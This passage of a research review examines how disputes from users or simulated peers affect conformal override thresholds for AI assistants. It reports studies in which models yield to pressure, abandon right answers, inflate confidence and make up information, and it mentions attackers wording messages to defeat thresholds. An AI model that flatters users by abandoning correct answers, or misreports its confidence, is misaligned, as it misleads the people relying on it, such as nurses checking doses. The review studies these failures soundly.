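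The 47.4% is a rough figure. The first run had 300 questions, so the band held only about 15 test questions in each split, and the result varied by about 20 points between splits. The band accounts for only 4 of the 14 points lost overall. Most of the loss comes from questions that the predictor always covered when no peers were present.

### Acting on the wrong answer

The peers also affect when a system acts on its own. Hu and Su applied the rule from Conformal Social Choice, under which the system acts if the set contains one answer and otherwise refers the question to a person. The combined predictor acted on 44.6% of questions without peers, but on 9.2% when six peers agreed on a wrong answer, because in most cases the pressure left two or more answers in the set.

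The rule caught most of the errors. In a typical split, the peers changed the predictor's top answer from right to wrong on 64 questions, and the system acted on the wrong answer in 12.1% of these, or about eight. But the system acted on only 9.2% of the 150 test questions, or about 14, so more than half of the answers it acted on were wrong. This proportion is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to limit the error rate among overrides.

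Qwen2.5-32B was the largest model in the study and the most confident before any peers appeared. It still acted on the wrong answer 71.4% of the time when the peers changed its answer from right to wrong, and it did worse on its own than the combined predictor.

### Reweighting and recalibrating

Weighted conformal prediction can't repair this loss if its weights depend only on the question. The questions are the same with and without peers, so every weight is 1 and the method is the same as unweighted conformal prediction. The weights would still be 1 even if a hospital knew which questions would come under pressure.

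Treating the whole transcript as the input would make the change a covariate shift, but calibration transcripts without objections still wouldn't overlap with disputed ones. Hu and Su add that an attacker can change the messages after seeing the weights, which leaves no fixed distribution to estimate. This is a good argument against reweighting under attack, but a weaker one for ordinary users, who don't usually choose their words to defeat a threshold.

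With the combined predictor, calibrating on questions under pressure brought average coverage back to 90.0% and coverage in the vulnerable band to 83.9%. It lowered the probability an option needs to enter the set from about 10% to 1%, which raised the average set size from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system then acted on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% with no peers and the original threshold. Most of that fall came from the pressure itself, since the system already acted on only 9.2% before the recalibration. By the same calculation as before, about a third of the answers it still acted on were wrong, which a coverage guarantee allows.

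Hu and Su argue that recalibration is impractical because a defender doesn't know in advance which questions an attacker will choose. A hospital is better placed, because its assistant can detect that the nurse has objected and switch to a threshold for disputes. But the hospital lacks labelled disputes that resemble future ones.

Their peers also differ from users, who can read the answer before deciding whether to object. Each condition fixes whether the peers are right, so a model that always ignored the wrong ones would do perfectly. If peers were right or wrong at random, regardless of the question, coverage would stay at 90% as long as they were right about four times in five, but users' objections are not random in this way. No published experiment appears to have tested a conformal threshold against objections from human users, so the evidence comes from simulated peers, multiple-choice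 questions and open-weight models of modest size.

### Confidence after a persuasive reply

Studies of user pressure use more realistic objections, though they measure calibration and answer changes instead of coverage. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model a question, replied with a message meant to talk it out of its answer, and let it answer again. Their main confidence score was the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, averaged so that longer answers weren't penalised.

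They report the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, they group answers by confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Questions | First answer | After a persuasive reply | After a persuasive reply, trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.4% | 26.4% | 2.3% |
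| SciQ (school science) | 7.3% | 21.6% | 6.4% |
| NaturalQuestions | 24.1% | 35.0% | 6.1% |

After the reply, the model was much more confident than its accuracy justified. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A threshold set on first answers would therefore let through many more errors on second answers.

The probe in the last column is a small network that computes a new confidence score from the model's internal state. Zhang and colleagues trained it so that its scores match the share of right answers in each confidence group at each turn. On three models and three datasets, its error after the persuasive reply was at most 9.2%.

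Good calibration is weaker than a finite-sample guarantee. The calibration error is an average over all answers, but an assistant overrides the user only when its confidence is high. An average of 2.3% could mean no gap between confidence and accuracy for 90% of answers and a gap of 23 points for the most confident 10%, where answers with a stated confidence of 95% would be right 72% of the time. The figure is also an estimate from one test set, with no bound on how far the true error might exceed it, and it applies to replies like the ones the researchers wrote.

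A conformal threshold also doesn't need good calibration, because it uses only the ranking. If a persuasive reply raised every confidence score in the same way, a threshold set on second answers would be higher but work as well as before. The hospital could use the probe's output as its confidence score and run Learn then Test on labelled disputes. This would give a guarantee, but the probe would help only if it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the old score did.

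### Naming another answer

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the user's stance from any answer the user names. On short factual questions, models changed their answers mainly when the user supplied an answer ("No, it's 500 mg") rather than just questioning theirs ("Are you sure?"). Stating the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model. Stating a plausible wrong answer made models abandon many right answers. Saying only "I think that's wrong" unsettled right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones.

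Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of objection also work differently inside a model. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found that a user's stated opinion influences the model before it retrieves an answer and biases what it retrieves, largely through particular attention heads (components that move information between words). When the user only asks "Are you sure?", different heads suppress the original answer. A threshold that a hospital calibrates on one kind of objection therefore may not hold for the other.

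Tran also compared four confidence measures on the same conversations, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Confidence measure | What happened after the user's second message |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | Fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was flat or rising |
| Probability of the answer's words | Often rose on the same turns |
| Probe trained on first answers, then frozen | Rose when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one |
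| Probability the model gives to "my answer is true" | Barely moved, except when the user argued for a wrong answer |

A single threshold could therefore make the assistant override less or more often after an objection, depending on which measure the developer picked. The last measure may help detect cases where the model wrongly yields. When the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, the probability it gave that its own answer was true fell by 0.85 on average. This result comes from 200 trivia questions and one small model.

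Tran took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept after the user asked again, and gave the model the option to abstain. It abstained on 94% of them, but also on 62% of the right answers it had kept. Asking once more corrected two of the 81 and starting a new chat corrected none, while telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%.

### How certainty affects yielding

Hu and Su found the largest losses where the model had been least sure, and two studies of user pressure found a similar pattern in larger models. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent a model's answer to each question was by sampling it 50 or 100 times. They then had the model choose from four options, after which a user suggested a fifth that was always wrong. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched to the fifth option.

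| Questions | Sampled answers all agreed | Sampled answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Guo and colleagues call the switching in the first column sycophancy and attribute the rise in the second to uncertainty. The first column is more worrying for a hospital, because an override threshold would select the answers it covers. The model had been completely consistent on most of the questions, so these answers also account for about 40% to 70% of the switches, depending on the subject. On diagnosis, the subject closest to the nurse's work, consistency barely reduced switching.

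In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed the same conversation with and without one line of pushback and compared how often the final answer changed, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway. On 240 moral questions, the effect of a mildly worded opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger when a model's earlier answers were split than when they all agreed. But for the three models it affected most, about half of the total effect came from questions on which the earlier answers had all agreed. The opinion had no effect on Claude Opus 5, however consistent its earlier answers were.

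The models' ranking by how much a user's stated opinion affected their answers was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user merely disputed the answer. So a developer who chose the model least affected by "I think it was wrong" would learn very little about how it responds to "Are you sure?". Because moral questions have no answer key, these results show that the answers change but not whether they get worse.

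### When an objection corrects an error

Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems to separate corrections from mistakes, and found that two Claude models behaved in opposite ways. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually worked the problem out again. Under the mild opposing opinion, it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without visible working and gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 17 points. An objection can therefore improve a model's answers, and a threshold that counts every change of answer as a failure doesn't account for this.

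The effect of pushback also depends on how long the model's reply can be. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), pushback left the accuracy of Qwen models unchanged or slightly lower when replies were limited to 96 tokens (short pieces of text), but raised it by 3.8 to 5.7 percentage points when the limit was 1,024. The paper gives a condition for when pushback helps in terms of a, the accuracy before pushback; c, the share of wrong answers that the model then corrects; and k, the share of right answers that it abandons.

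1. The model gains c(1 − a) right answers and loses ka.
2. Accuracy therefore rises when c(1 − a) > ka.
3. Rearranging gives a < c/(c + k).

The more accurate a model is, the harder this condition is to meet. If the user challenges every answer and the model is 95% accurate, the correction rate has to be more than 19 times the rate at which the model abandons right answers. In the invented disputes from earlier, 76 answers were right and 20 were wrong, so a ratio above 3.8 is enough. If real users tend to object to errors, experiments that challenge right and wrong answers alike may therefore understate how much an assistant would gain from reconsidering when users object.

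### Newer models and their stated confidence

Newer and more capable models give way less often. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, ran 60 models through scripted conversations in which a user keeps pressing over four turns, for instance by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54. Models that scored higher on a public capability index gave way less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64 in the first set of scenes and −0.69 in the second. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports rates for 38 of the models. The oldest third gave way in 43% of conversations, and models released since mid-2025 in 23%.

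This trend is weak evidence about overriding. Only two of Parikh's nine scenes concern facts, while the other seven involve requests such as a false doctor's note or praise for a bad plan. In both factual scenes the user is wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Parikh also didn't measure confidence.

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) measured current models' stated confidence on questions about space and physics. After a second turn in which others disagreed, average stated confidence went from 0.76 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 5, from 0.950 to 0.946 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.982 to 0.978 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. No model's average moved by more than 0.08 in any condition, although many answers changed. These results show no sign that stated confidence falls when a model has been argued out of a right answer, though averages could hide individual changes that cancel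 out. An assistant that acted whenever its stated confidence exceeded a fixed threshold would probably act on the user's wrong answer about as readily as on its own right one.

The probability a model assigns to the words of its answer may also fail to warn that it has abandoned a right answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that this probability tended to rise when the prompt included an opinion, even when the model had abandoned a right answer. The tendency was stronger in larger models.

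### Scoring the answer before the objection

A developer can avoid the score-mechanism shift by fixing the score before the assistant reads the objection. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it sees the user's next message. If the hospital's override threshold used a score recorded this way, the nurse's reply could not change that score.

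Selection is still a problem, and in the invented example it raises the error rate from 5% to 20.8%. A score recorded before the objection also doesn't account for any new information in the objection. If the nurse says that the child weighs 20 kg, not 10 kg, the old score is for a question that no longer applies. An assistant that relied on the old score would also miss the corrections that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made by working through the problem again.

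The hospital could combine the scores from before and after the objection, since conformal methods accept any score. But the second score again depends on what users say, so the disputes used for calibration would need to match future disputes in how often users are right and how often they propose another answer rather than only express doubt. Scripted experiments can't supply that mix, because the researcher decides how often the objector is right.

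## Observations of real users disputing an assistant

Logs of real conversations contain the mix of objections that scripted experiments lack, because users choose what to dispute. A hospital could use these logs to estimate how much users' choice of what to dispute raises its assistant's error rate, or as a source of disputes for calibration. Both uses require knowing who was right in each dispute, which logs seldom record.

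### What users do when an assistant contradicts them

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), which uses WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that people shared in exchange for free access. Huang looked for replies in which the assistant took a clear stance on a position the user had stated. For example, the nurse might write that the dose is 500 mg, and the assistant might reply that it is 250 mg.

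1. Search the logs for replies that challenge or endorse the user's position. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labels the stance without seeing what the user wrote next.
2. Give the conversation up to that reply to a language model, which plays the user and writes the next message.
3. Have another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, label each next message without knowing whether a person wrote it. A message counts as pushback if it doubts, disputes or rejects what the assistant said, or insists on the user's position.

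The main comparison covers 855 challenges and 922 endorsements from 2023 to 2025. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while the main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. Being contradicted therefore made real users 12 percentage points more likely to object but did not change the simulator's rate.

Part of this gap depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of the simulator's messages complained that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. In a sample of 40 of these simulated messages, about half actually insisted on the original position. Counting that share as pushback would narrow the gap from 12 points to between 5 and 8.

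Huang also had a model judge whether the assistant's position was right. The table shows how often each kind of reply led to pushback.

| Assistant's reply | Real users | Main simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users responded mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, and the simulator mainly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulator, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

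### The selection formula with measured rates

In the earlier invented example, the error rate was 5% overall and 20.8% among the answers users chose to dispute. Huang's rates for real users give a much smaller increase. Suppose the assistant takes 1,000 positions that contradict a user, and 95% of them are right. Users would dispute about 183 of the 950 right positions and 12 of the 50 wrong ones, so about 6.1% of the disputed positions would be wrong.

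If this held for a hospital, a guarantee over all answers would hold nearly as well for disputed ones. But at the same rates, users would not object to 38 of the 50 wrong positions, so their objections would be a poor way to find errors.

The 6.1% is uncertain even for WildChat, where sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 4.6% to 8%. The estimate also depends on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 rejudged the correctness of 150 challenges, and by its labels users disputed 13.8% of right challenges and 26.6% of wrong ones, which would make 9.2% of disputed positions wrong. With so few cases, users could be disputing wrong positions anywhere from about as often as right ones to nearly four times as often. The two judges agreed only moderately, and a "wrong" challenge was often an unwarranted refusal or objection rather than a false statement.

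Huang's sample also consists of clear, explicit challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, users pushed back only 8% to 10% of the time. The main comparison leaves out users who never replied. In a separate sample of 300 conversations, Huang counted such users as not pushing back, and the pushback rate after challenges was 14.0%. These lower rates don't by themselves change the 6.1%, because the formula depends only on the ratio between the two dispute rates. But the 6.1% would be too high if users who had spotted a real error were more likely than others to leave without replying.

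This illustration differs from an override certificate mainly because its positions come from chat logs, with no confidence threshold, and its 5% error rate is assumed. WildChat's users are also members of the public asking about many topics. A nurse who gives the same antibiotic every week should be better at spotting a wrong dose than they are, so the ratio on her ward could be well above the 1.2 that Huang's main figures imply.

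### Calibrating on simulated disputes

A developer without labelled disputes could simulate them from questions with known answers. A threshold calibrated on these would carry a guarantee for real users only if simulated and real disputes were exchangeable. The next table applies the selection formula to both sets of dispute rates, again assuming that 5% of all positions are wrong.

| Judge of correctness | Who disputes | Right challenges disputed | Wrong challenges disputed | Disputed positions that are wrong |
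|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Real users | 19.3% | 23.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Main simulator | 21.1% | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Real users | 13.8% | 26.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Main simulator | 25.4% | 49.5% | 9.3% |

By the main judge's labels, simulated disputes contain nearly twice the share of errors that real disputes do, so the two are not exchangeable. By Claude's labels, the shares are almost equal, because the simulator objected about twice as often as real users did, to both right and wrong challenges. The evidence that the error rates differ is therefore weaker than Huang's main result suggests.

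The simulated and real disputes would still not be exchangeable, because the messages differ. Simulated users complained more often than real users that the assistant had misread them, and they never changed the subject, while 6% to 10% of real users did.

Calibrating on disputes with too many errors should make the threshold stricter, but the threshold also depends on the scores that the assistant gives after reading the objection. If the simulator's objections tend to include correct facts, they may lower the assistant's confidence in its wrong answers. A real user who only repeats a claim would not have this effect, so a threshold set on simulated disputes could be too low, though Huang did not test this.

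Some simulators came closer to real users in how they responded to being contradicted. In smaller tests of about 200 conversations, a challenge raised pushback by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 points for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 12 for real users. But both objected more than twice as often as real users did. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most realistic overall rate, but the test was too small to distinguish it from real users or the main simulator. GPT-6.1 Sol also came closer in its response to contradiction, but its pushback after challenges rose from 26% when the assistant was judged right to 62% when it was judged wrong, and the response to errors matters more for an override certificate than the response to disagreement.

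Prompting did not fix this. Showing the main simulator examples of real users' messages brought its overall objection rate closer to theirs, but it still objected to challenges and endorsements about equally often. When told to use only what the user had shown they knew, it again objected more often to challenges than to endorsements, but it still disputed 52.0% of the wrong challenges, compared with 53.7% before.

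Training a user simulator on real conversations may work better. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid people to answer exam questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. A simulator without special training greatly overestimated how often people would end up with the right answer, because it didn't reproduce their mistakes. After training on the real conversations, the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy on new questions rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. These figures concern only the final answers, so they don't show whether the trained simulator objects to the same replies as people do.

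Simulated users can sound like real users but object to errors at a different rate. *SWE-Together* (2026) reports that human annotators could not reliably distinguish its simulated programmers from real ones. But someone reading one conversation at a time could easily miss that simulated users object to errors twice as often as real users, because that difference only appears across many conversations.

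### How often users correct assistants

In some settings, users dispute an assistant's output often enough for researchers to collect real examples. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) recorded programmers working with coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average in other areas.

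The rates also depend on what researchers count, so a certificate needs one fixed definition of a dispute. *WildReward* (2026) found negative feedback in 17% of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. *WildFeedback* (2024) used the same collection and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8% of multi-turn conversations, although a whole conversation offers more chances for feedback than a single message.

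Most corrections do not dispute facts. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 16,000 agent sessions for words that signal a correction and found them in 38.7% of sessions with more than one turn. Of roughly 12,000 correction messages, about 7,000 complained that the agent had lost track of the context. Only 316 concerned invented information, or about one for every 38 multi-turn sessions. A quarter of the sessions came from the programming collection that Baumann and colleagues also used, so the two studies are not independent.

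Many user corrections have no right answer that someone could look up. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to anyone who asked the same question. By this classification, 47.9% of the feedback would, and the rest reflected personal wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the classifications in a sample.

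### How often users are right

Nobody appears to have measured how often the user is right in a large sample of real disputes with independently checked answers. The smaller studies contain examples of users being right and of users being wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes an expert on Italian comics who questioned a model until it made something up, and a user who dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. *WildReward* notes that users complained when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request.

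Every question in Chang and colleagues' experiment had a known answer, so it was possible to count how often users were right. When people answered a question alone and then with the chatbot's help, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. In more than 300 conversations, the user ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself. In 36% of those conversations, GPT-4o had given the right answer and the user rejected or ignored it.

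A hospital could copy this design by giving nurses questions with known answers and recording which of the assistant's replies they dispute. It would then know whether each disputed reply was correct. But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when researchers choose the question and pay ten cents for a right answer. Nurses in such a study would also have no patient or chart that might give them a good reason to object. Their disputes would support a guarantee for other test sessions, but not necessarily for their ward.

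### Errors that draw no objection

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The model found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The 79% figure overstates how often users let errors pass, because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, which left no later message where the user could object. In conversations with more than one turn, the share of failures without an overt sign was 50%.

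Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. Failures became much rarer, but most still drew no sign from the user. These conversations were all single-turn, so users had no later message in which to object, and the test can't show whether they have become better at catching errors.

Some users notice a problem and say nothing. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), users said they gave up on conversations that had drifted off course instead of giving more precise feedback. Under deadline pressure, they also passed the assistant's output along with little checking. An override certificate does not cover these cases. In the illustration with 1,000 positions, even a perfect override rule could address only the 12 wrong positions that users disputed, leaving the other 38 unchanged.

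### Labels that the logs do not contain

The user's reaction is not a reliable substitute for the missing label. In the same illustration, labeling the assistant wrong whenever the user objects and right whenever the user accepts would mark 195 positions as wrong, of which only 12 really were, and would mark 38 errors as right. These labels would mislead anyone setting an override threshold, because they would mark every disputed position as an error.

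A user's departure is also ambiguous. The nurse might stop writing because the assistant has convinced her, because she has given up on it, or because she has gone to ask the pharmacist. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much missing sessions could change the average success score in their data. A model rated the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

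Students returning to an assistant is not evidence that its answers were right. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs donated by 36 students and found that the strongest predictor of greater use in the following week was how often ChatGPT had apologised. The students may have valued the corrections, but apologies for correct answers might bring them back just as well. A lack of thanks is also weak evidence, since *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that positive feedback was rare even though later messages often contained complaints.

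A developer could ask another model to label the disputes, but its labels are least reliable in the hard cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in model answers and asked a model to revise each answer, once with feedback pointing out the error and once without. They selected the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of these cases when a larger model wrote the revisions, and in 80.9% when a smaller one did. With feedback from real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%, but these are less reliable because the automatic check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human annotators.

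The larger model was also worse at judging errors it couldn't fix without help. It preferred the corrected answer in 72.2% of those cases, compared with 87.7% for errors it could fix alone. Wrong overrides are likely to involve such errors, because the assistant has kept its answer after reconsidering it. If the labelling model also misjudges them, it will mark some wrong overrides as right, and the hospital's threshold will be too low.

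Even a human expert has to work out what a user is disputing. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) extracted factual claims from 3,000 WildChat conversations. One extraction method found about 10 claims per conversation and another about 30. The dataset labels whether each claim is worth checking, but not whether it is true. The shortage of labels also rules out online methods that need the right answer after every case.

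Programming may be the easiest place to start, because a developer can run tests on the disputed code. *SWE-Together* already turns recorded sessions into tasks with measurable outcomes. Tests can show whether the code works, but many corrections in the logs are about whether it does what the user wanted, which tests can't show.

### The missing audit

A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no audit of a conformal threshold on disputes between real users and an assistant. The search would have missed earlier papers, company reports and news coverage. The nearest match was *Conf-Gen* (2026), which uses a conformal rule to decide when a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions to answer an ambiguous request. The search also found Wang and colleagues' rule for debates among models, but neither case involves a user rejecting an answer.

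An audit of a deployed rule would take a random sample of the disputes in which the rule overrode the user, and have an expert check each one without seeing the assistant's confidence score. Companies that run assistants have the conversations but lack the correct answers to check them against. Anthropic says of its own study that chat transcripts give little information about what people did afterwards.
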